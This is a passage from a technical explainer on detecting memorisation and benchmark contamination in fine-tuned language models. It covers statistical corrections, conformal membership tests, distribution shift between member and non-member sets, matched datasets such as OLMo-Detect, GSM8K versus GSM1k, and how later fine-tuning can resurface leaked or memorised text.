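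Two methods are commonly used to correct for testing many subsets, 20 in this case. Both use each subset's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, and flags subsets until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subsets. It finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most r × 0.05/20, and flags the subsets with the r smallest p-values. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006 and the rest are above 0.05, Holm's method flags one subset and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three.

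Both corrections have to include every comparison the evaluator ran. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies them to all the comparisons in an analysis so that users can't correct for only the ones they choose to report.

### How an average hides rare memorisation

Even a large, well-designed test can miss memorisation that affects only a few items. Suppose a model would answer 60% of both members and non-members correctly without memorisation, but recalls the answers to 1% of members. It would have got 60% of those right anyway, so recall creates an accuracy gap of only 1% × 40%, or 0.4 percentage points. A test needs about 235,000 members and as many non-members to detect a gap that small 80% of the time.

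| Members recalled outright | Accuracy gap | Items needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 points | 380 |
| 10% | 4 points | 2,400 |
| 5% | 2 points | 9,400 |
| 1% | 0.4 points | 235,000 |

The average loss has the same weakness. Baidoo and Diboo (2026) point out in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that two groups with similar means can have very different tails (the extreme ends of their distributions). For example, if 10 of 1,000 members have a loss of 0.1 and every other text has a loss of 2.0, the averages of the two groups differ by 0.019, but the lowest 0.5% of each group differ by 1.9.

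Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. With a swapped-halves design, the evaluator can count how many items only the model trained on them gets right, and how many only the other model gets right. Two runs on identical data would also disagree on some questions, so the evaluator needs their rate of disagreement as a baseline.

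#### How rare memorisation is in practice

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (November 2026) measured how often fine-tuned models reproduce their training data word for word. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B for one epoch on a million short sequences from each of six sources. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 50 exactly. They excluded sequences the base model could already complete.

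| Source | Sequences memorised |
|---|---|
| Web pages (FineWeb) | 0.015% |
| Books (PG-19) | 0.053% |
| Maths web pages (OpenWebMath) | 0.31% |
| Computer code (The Stack) | 2.56% |
| Chatbot conversations (WildChat) | 4.09% |
| Company emails (Enron) | 4.59% |

At the rate for web pages, a random sample of 1,000 members would have about a 14% chance of containing at least one memorised sequence. The higher rates may partly reflect repeated templates, such as email disclaimers, which a model can complete without having trained on that exact sequence.

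Larger models probably memorise more. Across five Qwen models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the memorisation rate by an estimated 2.5 on conversations, 2.7 on code and 6.8 on web pages. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only five models.

The researchers' classifier learns from one earlier fine-tuning run to predict, before fine-tuning, which sequences a model will memorise. For Pythia, the 1% of sequences with the highest predicted risk contained 95% of the memorised web pages but only 7% of the memorised conversations. Memorisation is more common in conversations and harder to predict.

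To check that the flagged sequences mattered, the study removed the riskiest 10% of the code and fine-tuned a Qwen model again. Memorisation fell from 3.72% to 1.87%. Removing a random 10% instead lowered it only to 3.65%. The study covers ordinary text prediction, not instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

An evaluator could use such a classifier to search for rare memorisation. Among the 0.1% of web pages with the highest predicted risk, the memorisation rate was roughly 57 per 1,000, about 380 times the overall rate. The evaluator would have to select the non-members with the same classifier. High-risk sequences also tend to be more predictable, which would otherwise account for part of the gap between members and non-members.

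Choosing a score that non-members rarely achieve also helps. If a model can reproduce 1% of members word for word and almost no non-members, 1,000 items on each side should give about ten successes among members and zero or one among non-members. That is fairly clear evidence, even though the same sample would be far too small to detect a 0.4-point accuracy gap.

### Testing a single item

None of this shows whether the model memorised a particular item. The conformal test of Cooper and colleagues addresses this by comparing one text, called the candidate, with a set of matched non-members, called controls. It works as follows:

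1. Choose N controls in the same way as the candidate, with the same source, format and length, and make sure they are not in the training data.
2. Fix the model, the prompt and the score in advance. The score could be the probability that the model continues a passage's first 50 tokens with its actual next 50.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate α, such as 1%.
4. Score the candidate and all the controls in exactly the same way.
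5. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

6. If p is at most α, conclude that the model memorised the candidate. Otherwise, draw no conclusion.

Suppose there are 999 controls and α is 1%. If four controls score at least as high as the candidate, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.5%, and the evaluator can claim memorisation. If ten do, p = 1.1%, which is above α. The candidate therefore has to beat the tenth-highest control score. With N controls, the p-value can never be lower than 1/(N + 1), so 200 controls cannot support a claim at the 0.1% level, however high the candidate scores.

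The probability of wrongly flagging a non-member chosen in the same way as the controls is at most α. Its score is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores, so the chance that it ranks in the top 1% is 1%. This requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

The test requires controls that are true non-members and properly matched to the candidate. Training texts mislabelled as controls can only make the test miss memorisation, but if the controls are harder to predict than the candidate, the threshold is too low and the test produces false claims of memorisation. Evaluators who held out fine-tuning data at random have an advantage because the held-out items are matched by design.

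The guarantee on the false-positive rate also holds only on average over the sets of controls an evaluator might draw. With 5,000 controls and α at 0.1%, the true rate would exceed 0.1% for 44% of those sets, although it would be below 0.18% for 95% of them.

#### The Wikipedia results

In the Wikipedia test of OLMo 2 32B, the model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of members. The false-positive rate estimated from the controls was 1.84%, and dividing 1.84 by 7.54 gives the 24% mentioned earlier. The comparison doesn't show which successes came from memorisation.

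For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% for members and 0.04% for controls. Long passages are much harder to reproduce by chance, so reproducing one is stronger evidence of memorisation.

Cooper and colleagues then scored each continuation by its exact probability, with α at about 0.1%. To pass, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95, because many short continuations are easy to guess, while a 50-token continuation needed only about 9 in a million. After subtracting the false-positive rate, 1.06% of members passed with 10 tokens and 2.64% with 50. The longer continuations gave more evidence of memorisation, although the model reproduced them far less often.

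Twelve of the 5,000 controls turned out to be mislabelled, as they contained text from before the model's training cutoff. Removing these 12 raised the estimated share of memorised members from 0.44% to 3.06% at a false positive rate of about 0.02%, the strictest the controls could support. The effect was large because the highest-scoring control sets the threshold at that rate.

#### Applying the test to exam questions

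A correct answer to a single exam question is almost no evidence that the model memorised it. The hospital's model answers 70% of non-members correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and there are 1,000 controls, the same method gives a right answer to question 417 a p-value of 701/1,001, or 0.70. For stronger evidence, the evaluator would need a score that few non-members match, such as the probability that the model completes the question's exact wording from its first few words.

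Single-item results can also be unstable. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) estimated the chance that a strong membership test would correctly identify each training text. Texts that the model processed later in training were easier to identify, and for some texts the test did no better than chance. A claim about a single item therefore applies to the model tested and might not hold for another model trained the same way.

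Testing more items produces more false claims. With α at 0.1%, the test would wrongly flag about five of 5,000 non-members. Keeping the chance of even one false claim among 5,000 candidates below 0.1% would require about five million controls. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more practical if a small share of the claims can be false, but its guarantee requires scores that rarely tie, so it doesn't cover simple right-or-wrong scoring.

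#### When a candidate misses the threshold

A candidate that misses the threshold may still be memorised, because the model may have stored the text in a way that this prompt or score doesn't reveal. The test limits false claims of memorisation but doesn't limit how much memorisation goes undetected.

In the test on whole books, the amount of memorisation found depended heavily on the score. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data. They set the threshold at the highest score of any passage in a later novel by the same author, so the test has no guaranteed false-positive rate. Using exact probabilities, they found that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear in the model's output within 100,000 attempts, so an evaluator who relied on sampled text would have missed most of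 the memorisation.

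## Subsets that differ in date, source, style or difficulty

Comparing members with non-members can falsely indicate memorisation when the non-members are harder to predict, just as the test for single items can when its controls are harder to predict than the candidate. Suppose the hospital trains its model on exam questions from 2015 to 2020 and uses questions from 2026 as non-members. The newer questions ask about drugs and guidelines that the base model has barely seen, so the model would do worse on them even if it had never trained on the older ones. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the two subsets that is not caused by training on them. It can create a gap when the model has memorised nothing, or hide memorisation that did occur.

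### Guessing membership without the model

A simple way to expose a shift is to train a blind classifier, one with no access to the language model, to tell the two subsets apart. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did this for eight datasets that researchers had built to evaluate membership tests. In one, WikiMIA, the members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best published test identified 43.2% of the members. A program that guessed "member" if the latest date in a passage was before 2023 identified 52.3%, and a classifier trained on word counts identified 94.7%.

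A good result on WikiMIA is therefore no evidence that a test detects memorisation. The blind methods beat the best published result on all eight datasets, though on one the AUCs were close, at 0.799 and 0.796.

Meeus and colleagues reported the same problem in the same week of 2024, and their review lists the words that their blind classifier relied on most:

| Dataset | Blind AUC | What separated the groups |
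|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.99 | Years, such as 2014 and 2023 |
| Excerpts from copyrighted books | 0.94 | Contractions, such as "didn't" |
| Old books from Project Gutenberg, complete | Nearly 1.00 | Standard text that the website adds |
| The same books without the first and last tenth | 0.89 | Old spellings and offensive terms |
| Academic papers | 0.69 | Years in the citations |
| Abstracts of academic papers | 0.60 | Topic words, such as "github" |

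The Project Gutenberg books show how hard it is to remove a shift between members and non-members by hand. The dataset's builders restricted both groups to books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the website had changed its standard preface over the years. For example, a link that once ended in ".htm" later ended in ".html". Using clues like this in the first 1,000 characters, Das and colleagues identified 55.1% of the members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 18.8% for the best test that used a model. They still identified 16.6% when they used only the text of the books.

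Choosing texts from just before and just after a model's training cutoff reduces the differences between members and non-members. Meeus and colleagues compared papers from February 2023, which were in the training data of the open model OpenLLaMA, with papers from March 2023, which were not. The blind AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.53. However, Das and colleagues found that the March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command for papers submitted to a conference with a March deadline.

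A shift also makes false-positive rates unreliable. An evaluator might choose a cutoff that only 5% of the 2023 Wikipedia pages pass. A page about 2014 that the model never trained on could pass far more often, because the model has read a lot about 2014 elsewhere. For this reason, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that such tests can't show that a company used someone's data. They recommend that data owners plant a random string in their data instead. Suppose the owner picks the string at random from 1,000 candidates before publication. If the model didn't train on that string, the probability that it gives the string one of the ten lowest losses among the 1,000 is at most 1%.

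It is safer to remove a shift from the subsets than to correct for it later by subtracting whatever a blind classifier can achieve. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried a careful version of this correction with classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Braun estimated how well differences in the texts alone would let these classifiers separate the two groups, and subtracted that estimate. In four checks on deliberately contaminated models, the estimate's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance variation the result had to exceed. After Braun allowed for this noise, the only significant result lost its significance, with its p-value rising from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

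### Results with matched subsets

OLMo-Detect, which Shi and colleagues published in October 2026, tests how well members can still be told from non-members when the subsets are closely matched. It uses the open OLMo 2 models, whose developers released the data for every training stage, including fine-tuning. For each of nine kinds of data, Shi and colleagues chose non-members from the same source as the training data. They discarded any candidate in which 20% or more of the 13-word sequences also occurred in the training data. The texts they kept had an average overlap of 5.3%.

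They then picked members to match these non-members. A search program looked for a set of training texts with the same number of items, almost the same total length and the most similar word frequencies. Where the texts had dates, the program matched those too.

Differences in quality needed a different solution, because OLMo 2's developers had kept only the better texts from some sources, leaving only rejected texts as non-members. For programming questions and answers, for example, they required at least 3 votes for the question and 5 for the answer. Shi and colleagues took non-members from just below such thresholds and members from just above them, so the two groups were nearly equal in quality.

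After this matching, a blind classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, and between 0.48 and 0.52 on each kind of data. The researchers then ran 18 membership tests. Two tied for the best average AUC, 0.68, and the 15 that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.58. One of the top two was also one of the simplest. It divides the model's loss by a measure of how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

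Results on the fine-tuning data varied widely. These are average AUCs for the eight tests that worked best overall:

| Training method | Data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Multilingual instructions (Aya) | 0.59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chatbot conversations (WildChat) | 0.62 |
| Preference tuning | Chatbot conversations | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K maths problems | 0.90 |
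| Reinforcement learning | MATH competition problems | 0.74 |

OLMo 2 also trained on GSM8K data (grade-school word problems) at an earlier stage, where the AUC was 0.88. This may be why the model's reinforcement-learning problems were easy to detect through the loss, although other studies found almost no such signal after reinforcement learning. Repetition doesn't explain the difference between kinds of data, since members from ordinary web pages appeared nine times on average and had an AUC of only 0.62, while the MATH problems appeared 1.5 times.

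To measure the effect of the matching, Shi and colleagues also kept the non-members for seven kinds of data but replaced the members with randomly chosen training texts, matched only in number and length. The AUC of every test they compared changed significantly on at least three of the seven. The largest change for each test was between 0.09 and 0.42.

The changes went in both directions. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of plain perplexity rose by 0.29, while that of the compression-based test fell by 0.31. A shift can therefore hide memorisation as well as exaggerate it. If the hospital's base model gets 50% of the members and 62% of the non-members right, and memorising raises the member score by 12 points, the fine-tuned model could show no gap between the two groups.

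AUCs changed by at most 0.12 for tests that didn't rely on the probability of the text. Even on the matched data, these tests had average AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.59, so the small change isn't a good reason to prefer them.

### Non-members made by editing members

An evaluator without suitable non-members might make some by rewording training items, which keeps the topic, source and length the same. But the reworded text is usually less natural than the original, and a model may assign the original a higher probability for that reason.

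*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) measured this effect in September 2026 using verified counts of how often each text appeared in training. The study took sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six classic novels and looked up the number of exact copies in OLMo 2's main pre-training data. For 92 of these sentences, Nik Khah replaced one word with a near-synonym and checked that the new sentence appeared nowhere in the data.

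The models gave the original a lower loss than the edited version in 92% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model's size. The median difference was about 0.4 nats (natural-log units) per token, which means each token of the original was about 1.5 times as probable on average. If this difference came from memorisation, it should have been larger for sentences with more copies. In the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, it was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.33 to 0.57, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

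For most ordinary sentences, the gap in likelihood between the original and a reworded version measures word choice. Jane Austen wrote "quite a week" because it sounded better there than "rather a week", and a model trained on a lot of English also assigns it a higher probability. A test that used this gap to pick the original from each pair would be right more than 90% of the time, which would look like strong evidence of memorisation.

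The pattern changed for twelve famous lines, such as the openings of novels, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. Their gap grew with model size, from 0.55 nats in the smallest model to 0.93 in the largest. The sentences were the same for every model, so memorisation explains this growth better than word choice does. Fine-tuning may also produce such a gap, because it usually repeats its data. An evaluator can check by measuring the same gap in the base model and subtracting it.

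The AUC for the famous lines also changed with the choice of non-members. In the smallest model, loss separated the lines from their edited versions with an AUC of 0.83 (interval 0.65 to 0.98). When Nik Khah compared the same twelve lines with newly written modern sentences, the AUC was 0.94 (0.85 to 1.00). The intervals are wide because there are so few lines, and it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth. The modern sentences differ in style, which could make 0.94 too high. The edited versions still contain most of a famous line, so the model may partly remember them too, which would make 0.83 too low.

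Nik Khah's most careful comparison avoids the problem by testing two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, on the same sentences. The families trained on different collections of text, so a sentence can be common in one and rare in the other. If extra copies improve prediction, the family that saw a sentence more often should predict it better. Within each novel, this effect was very weak, with a rank correlation of −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter models, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Between the six novels, the correlation was −0.94. That could reflect memory of whole books, but it could also mean that one family predicts Melville's prose better for unrelated reasons. The correlation was weaker in the larger models, whereas memorisation normally increases with model size.

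### Filtered training sets

Even when both subsets come from the same source, the training items can be easier than the rest because of how the developer selected them. Developers often have a model attempt each problem and keep only the ones it solves, because those come with a worked answer to train on.

Suppose a bank contains 500 easy questions, which the base model gets right 90% of the time, and 500 hard ones, which it gets right 30% of the time. The developer lets the model answer each question once and keeps the questions it gets right for training. On average, the training set will contain 450 easy questions and 150 hard ones, and the rejected set will contain 50 easy and 350 hard ones. If the base model answers all the questions again, it will score 75% on the training set and 37.5% on the rejected set. An evaluator who used the rejected questions as non-members would therefore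 see a gap of 37.5 points before any fine-tuning.

Subtracting the base model's gap corrects the result in this example only if the base model answers the questions again in a new run. In the run that the developer used for selection, the base model got 100% of the members and 0% of the non-members right, because that is how the developer separated them. Subtracting that 100-point gap from the fine-tuned model's 37.5-point gap would give −62.5 points, and the evaluator would conclude that training on the questions had done great harm.

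The better solution is to apply the same filter to both subsets, as Das and colleagues recommend for filtered web data. The developer can filter the whole bank and then randomly divide the questions that pass. The result will apply only to questions like these, so it won't show how the model does on harder ones. If the training set already exists and only rejected items remain, the evaluator can compare items on either side of the threshold, as Shi and colleagues did, provided the filter used a score rather than a single right or wrong answer.

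### Newly written test sets: GSM8K and GSM1k

When a public test may have leaked into training data, evaluators sometimes write a new one and compare models' scores on the two. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

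GSM1k was carefully matched to GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. The researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's as closely as possible. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. When 14 people were given 15 minutes with each set, they solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.

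Some models, including many from the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. The strongest models of the time showed almost no drop, and Claude models did slightly better on it. With about 1,200 problems in each set and accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain an 8-point drop, though it could explain many drops of 2 or 3 points.

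The cause of the larger drops is harder to identify. Braun notes that the two sets are only approximately interchangeable, and that even this depends on how complete the matching was. The sets may also differ in difficulty. The difference in the timed check was 0.29 problems with a standard error of roughly 0.4, so GSM1k could be somewhat harder than GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed and found little difference between the sets, but both models were weak at this kind of problem and would probably have scored poorly on either set. The researchers may also have made GSM1k easier by dropping any problem on which a second person got a different answer from the writer, which removes faulty problems but probably some hard ones too.

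Difficulty alone isn't a good explanation for the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores. Every model answered the same two sets, so if GSM1k were simply harder, models with similar GSM8K scores should have dropped by similar amounts. But among models that scored above 70% on GSM8K, some scored much lower on GSM1k and others scored higher. Something about GSM8K seems to have helped particular models.

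Such a drop need not come from memorising the test questions. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models with larger drops also gave the GSM8K test questions higher probability, as they should if they had trained on them. The rank correlation was modest, at 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the questions fairly low probability, while the Llemma models, whose published training data contain a few GSM8K problems, gave them high probability and showed almost no drop. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained on problems similar to GSM8K, or picked the version of a model that did best on it. Either would raise GSM8K scores even if the model had never seen the test questions.

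*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) claims stronger evidence of memorisation. It rewrote GSM8K with the same wording, numbers and format, but changed the meaning of the arithmetic operators so that the solutions were new. Contamination scores ranged from 21% to 78% across models on the original GSM8K, but were 0% on the rewritten version for all four models tested. The paper concludes that only memorisation of the original text can explain the difference. But the score depends on how much a model's confidence in a problem changes when it is shown other problems from the same set beforehand. In the rewritten version, those other problems show the model how the unfamiliar operators work, which would raise its confidence whether or not it had memorised the original. The result is suggestive, but the two versions differ in more than whether they were in the training data.

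### Pooling different models

A shift can also come from the models rather than the items. Suppose one model gets 60% of all questions right, another gets 40%, and neither memorises anything. If 80% of the member results come from the stronger model and 80% of the non-member results from the weaker one, the pooled scores will be 56% and 44%, a 12-point gap caused entirely by the mix of models.

In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in financial forecasting. They asked seven models to predict whether stock prices would rise or fall on dates between 2019 and 2024, and counted a date as a member if it came before the model's training cutoff. The first version, from March 2026, reported that filtering out forecasts that looked memorised improved trading returns. A later version withdrew this claim after an audit.

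The older GPT-2 model had a cutoff in October 2019, so it contributed only 3.4% of the member results but 28.8% of the non-member results. A newer Qwen model with 3 billion parameters contributed 23.5% of the member results and 2.0% of the non-member results. The models' accuracies differed by as much as 30 points, so a substantial part of the difference between the pooled groups came from their different mixes of models. Within single models, the accuracy gap between members and non-members ranged from −0.6 to +4.7 points, and none of these gaps was clearly different from zero.

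Membership scores had the same problem. For each date, Roy and colleagues checked whether the scores could identify which of the seven models had that date in their training period. Raw loss did this almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. But the newer models give almost any text a lower loss than GPT-2 does, so the loss mainly identified the model. When the researchers put each model's scores on a common scale, the AUCs for all five membership scores fell to between 0.49 and 0.54.

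One model, TinyLlama, still seemed to show memorisation, with an AUC of 0.93 when the researchers analysed it alone. To test this, they compared only texts dated near its cutoff, where members and non-members are most alike. The AUC was 0.79 for texts dated within twelve months of the cutoff, 0.43 within six months and 0.38 within three. If the model had memorised the older texts, the difference between members and non-members should have remained even near the cutoff. A difference caused by gradual change in the texts over the years would disappear in this way.

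### Checks to run

An evaluator who didn't assign the items at random should run these checks before interpreting a gap. They are listed from least to most effort, and the first few often suffice.

1. Write down how each subset came about, including its dates, sources, authors, filters and file formats. If a rule applied to only one side, apply it to the other and rebuild the subsets. Also check that deduplication covered both sides equally.

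2. Train a blind classifier on the texts, keeping related items in the same fold. With 500 items on each side, an AUC of up to about 0.54 is within the range of chance. Look at the words it relies on, and at how many members it identifies at a 1% false-positive rate, since two groups can be alike on average and still differ in their unusual items. A classifier based on word counts may miss differences in difficulty, so a result near 0.5 doesn't end the checks.

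3. Check the answer key and the grading program on both subsets. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined differences between languages on a translated maths test, where contamination of the English version was a plausible explanation. Correcting the translations and improving how the program extracted answers closed much of the gap.

4. Run the base model on both subsets, with new answers rather than any the developer used to select the items. If it already shows a gap, the subsets differ or the base model has seen some of the items. Testing unrelated models of similar ability helps to distinguish these, because a difference in difficulty should affect most of them.

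5. Calculate the gap separately for each model, and for each source or topic that has enough items. Combine the results only afterwards, giving each group the same weight on both sides.

6. Repeat the comparison with a second set of non-members from a different source, or with only the items closest to the cutoff date or quality threshold. If the gap changes a lot, report the range, because the data can't show which set of non-members is right.

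7. If the gap survives but the subsets still differ, and the fine-tuning recipe is available, pool the items and use a swapped-halves design with a random split, which also cancels differences in difficulty that no classifier or matching procedure has found.

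## Exposure before fine-tuning and training after it

The base model's training data may contain much of the public web, including exam questions, so the model may have trained on members, non-members or both before the fine-tuning under test. Developers also often keep training a model after that fine-tuning, which can shrink the gap between members and non-members without removing what the model memorised.

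### How earlier exposure changes the gap

Suppose the hospital's fine-tuned model answers 70% of questions correctly if it never trained on them at any stage. For questions that appeared only in the base model's training data, the figure is 82%. It is 92% for questions that appeared only in the fine-tuning data and 95% for questions that appeared in both. The gap then depends on which questions the base model had trained on:

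| In the base model's training data | Members | Non-members | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither subset | 92% | 70% | 22 points |
| Both subsets | 95% | 82% | 13 points |
| Non-members only | 92% | 82% | 10 points |
| Members only | 95% | 70% | 25 points |

When an evaluator splits a public question bank at random, the model may have seen questions from both subsets before fine-tuning. This earlier exposure shrinks the gap between members and non-members, because fine-tuning adds less on questions the model already partly knows. A 13-point gap still fairly measures what this fine-tuning added on the questions it used, but the 82% score on non-members is 12 points higher than the model would get on new questions.

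When a developer fine-tunes on private questions and takes the non-members from a public benchmark, only the non-members are exposed before fine-tuning. If that benchmark appeared often enough in the earlier training data for the model to get 96% of it right, the gap would be −4 points. If the developer instead fine-tunes on public practice questions and writes new ones as non-members, only the members are exposed beforehand.

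A model's earlier exposure to the members can matter more in a short fine-tuning run. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to match medical terms with their codes in a catalogue of symptoms. The model learned terms more accurately if it already partly associated them with their codes, and it learned those with the strongest associations earliest, around epochs 4 to 8. After a few epochs, a model could therefore recall members it partly knew before fine-tuning much better than members that were new to it.

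### Leaked questions that resurface after fine-tuning

To correct for exposure before fine-tuning, a tester can run the base model on both subsets and subtract any gap in its scores from the fine-tuned model's gap. This works only if the earlier exposure affects the base model's scores, and Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) found in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* that it may not.

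One study continued pre-training four small open models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and maths. For one version of each model, the researchers scattered five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP (a set of short Python programming tasks) through the first 2 billion tokens. The other version trained without the test questions. In the model they tracked most closely, the contaminated version's scores jumped and then fell back as training continued on clean text. By the end, the contaminated and clean versions had almost the same accuracy.

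Kocyigit and Yildirim then fine-tuned both versions on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contain none of the test questions. The contaminated versions again scored higher after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning with GRPO, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by up to 4.

After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller advantage on related tests that had not leaked, namely GSMPlus (altered GSM8K problems) and HumanEval (another set of Python tasks). In maths, the advantage of larger models was more specific to GSM8K than that of smaller models after supervised fine-tuning, and less specific to it after reinforcement learning.

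Reinforcement learning may have turned the leaked questions into more general skill. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the leaked questions helped partly because they were high-quality and used the evaluation's exact prompt format. The GSMPlus result is weaker evidence of general skill than the HumanEval result, because a model that partly remembers a GSM8K problem may find the altered version in GSMPlus easier.

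These effects are small for tests of this size. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions and MBPP has 500, so at accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two models is about 4 points for GSM8K and 6 for MBPP. Randomness in training adds further uncertainty. A single difference of 2 to 4 points would be weak evidence, but the results are convincing mainly because the pattern recurs across models and in both maths and code.

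#### Why subtracting the base model's score isn't enough

Exposure is dormant if it has no visible effect on the base model but affects scores after more training. The base-adjusted gap can't remove it. Suppose that fine-tuning on a question raises accuracy by 6 points, and that the non-members come from a leaked benchmark. The base model scores 55% on both subsets, so the evaluator subtracts nothing. Fine-tuning then raises the non-members by an extra 4 points because the model starts producing the leaked answers, and the measured gap is only 2 points. With 2,000 items in each subset, the 90% interval would run from −0.5 to 4.5 points, and the evaluator would wrongly report that training on an item added less than 5 points.

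Using the base model as the cleaner reference is standard practice. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, use it because a strictly clean model is often unavailable. Their method for correcting inflated scores needs only a reference with less exposure than the model under test. Their experiments met this condition because they deliberately leaked the benchmark questions during fine-tuning. An evaluator who downloads a public base model can't be sure that this condition holds.

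A swapped-halves design handles earlier exposure better, because both models start from the same base model and the effects of that exposure cancel out, as differences in difficulty do. The result is still specific to that base model. If the base model had already partly learned the questions, the gap would probably be smaller than with a base model that had never seen them.

Fine-tuning doesn't always restore a model's recall of leaked answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. They then fine-tuned the models on MATH's training problems. The loss on the test problems fell if the pre-training data had contained fewer than 10 copies of the test set and rose if it had contained more than 10.

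On problems with changed numbers, the loss fell in 14 of 17 conditions, so the models were learning something general. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning taught the contaminated models to generalise but also made them forget the leaked solutions, and that for models this small the forgetting mattered more. Kocyigit and Yildirim used larger models, only five copies and accuracy instead of loss, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Together, though, they mean an evaluator can't assume whether dormant exposure will widen or narrow the gap. If fine-tuning makes a model worse at heavily leaked non-members, the gap widens.

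### Recall of books outside the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can also bring out memorised text that has little to do with the fine-tuning data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, using only books by the novelist Haruki Murakami. When given summaries of books by other authors, the fine-tuned models reproduced passages from books by more than 30 of these authors word for word, including single stretches of over 460 words. Before fine-tuning, the longest stretch that GPT-4o reproduced from any of the 81 test books was 26 words.

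When the researchers fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories instead, the models produced almost no long matches with *The Handmaid's Tale*, so learning to expand summaries doesn't explain the matches. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's.

What happened is clearer for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta released both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions. The base model readily reproduced text from the books, but the instruction-tuned version hardly did. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned version on Murakami restored most of the recall, so instruction training had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

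The paper's best-known figure, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much less secure. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measurement behind it is invalid. It counts any run of five matching words, pools 100 attempts at each passage, and uses summaries that may leak some of the book's wording. Researchers normally require a match of about 37 words as evidence of memorisation.

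The paper's own breakdown partly supports Cooper's criticism. In the experiments across authors, 77% of the words counted as reproduced were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Some books are clear exceptions. For *Coraline*, runs of at least 50 words from GPT-4o covered 69% of the text. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal what a model memorised earlier.

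An evaluator would count passages by other authors as non-members in this experiment. The fine-tuned model reproduces some of them, so the gap between members and non-members understates how much of its output comes from memory. Testing the model before fine-tuning would not reveal this, because it reproduced almost nothing at that stage.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, ran a matched control. The same later fine-tuning raised recall from 42% to 63% in a model that had trained on the items, but did not raise it in a model that had not. This may be because fine-tuning changes a model's output faster than its internal workings. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on some of its rules. The fine-tuning quickly suppressed the other behaviour,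 but the internal representations that supported it changed slowly. They saw a similar pattern in natural language.

#### A test that found little effect

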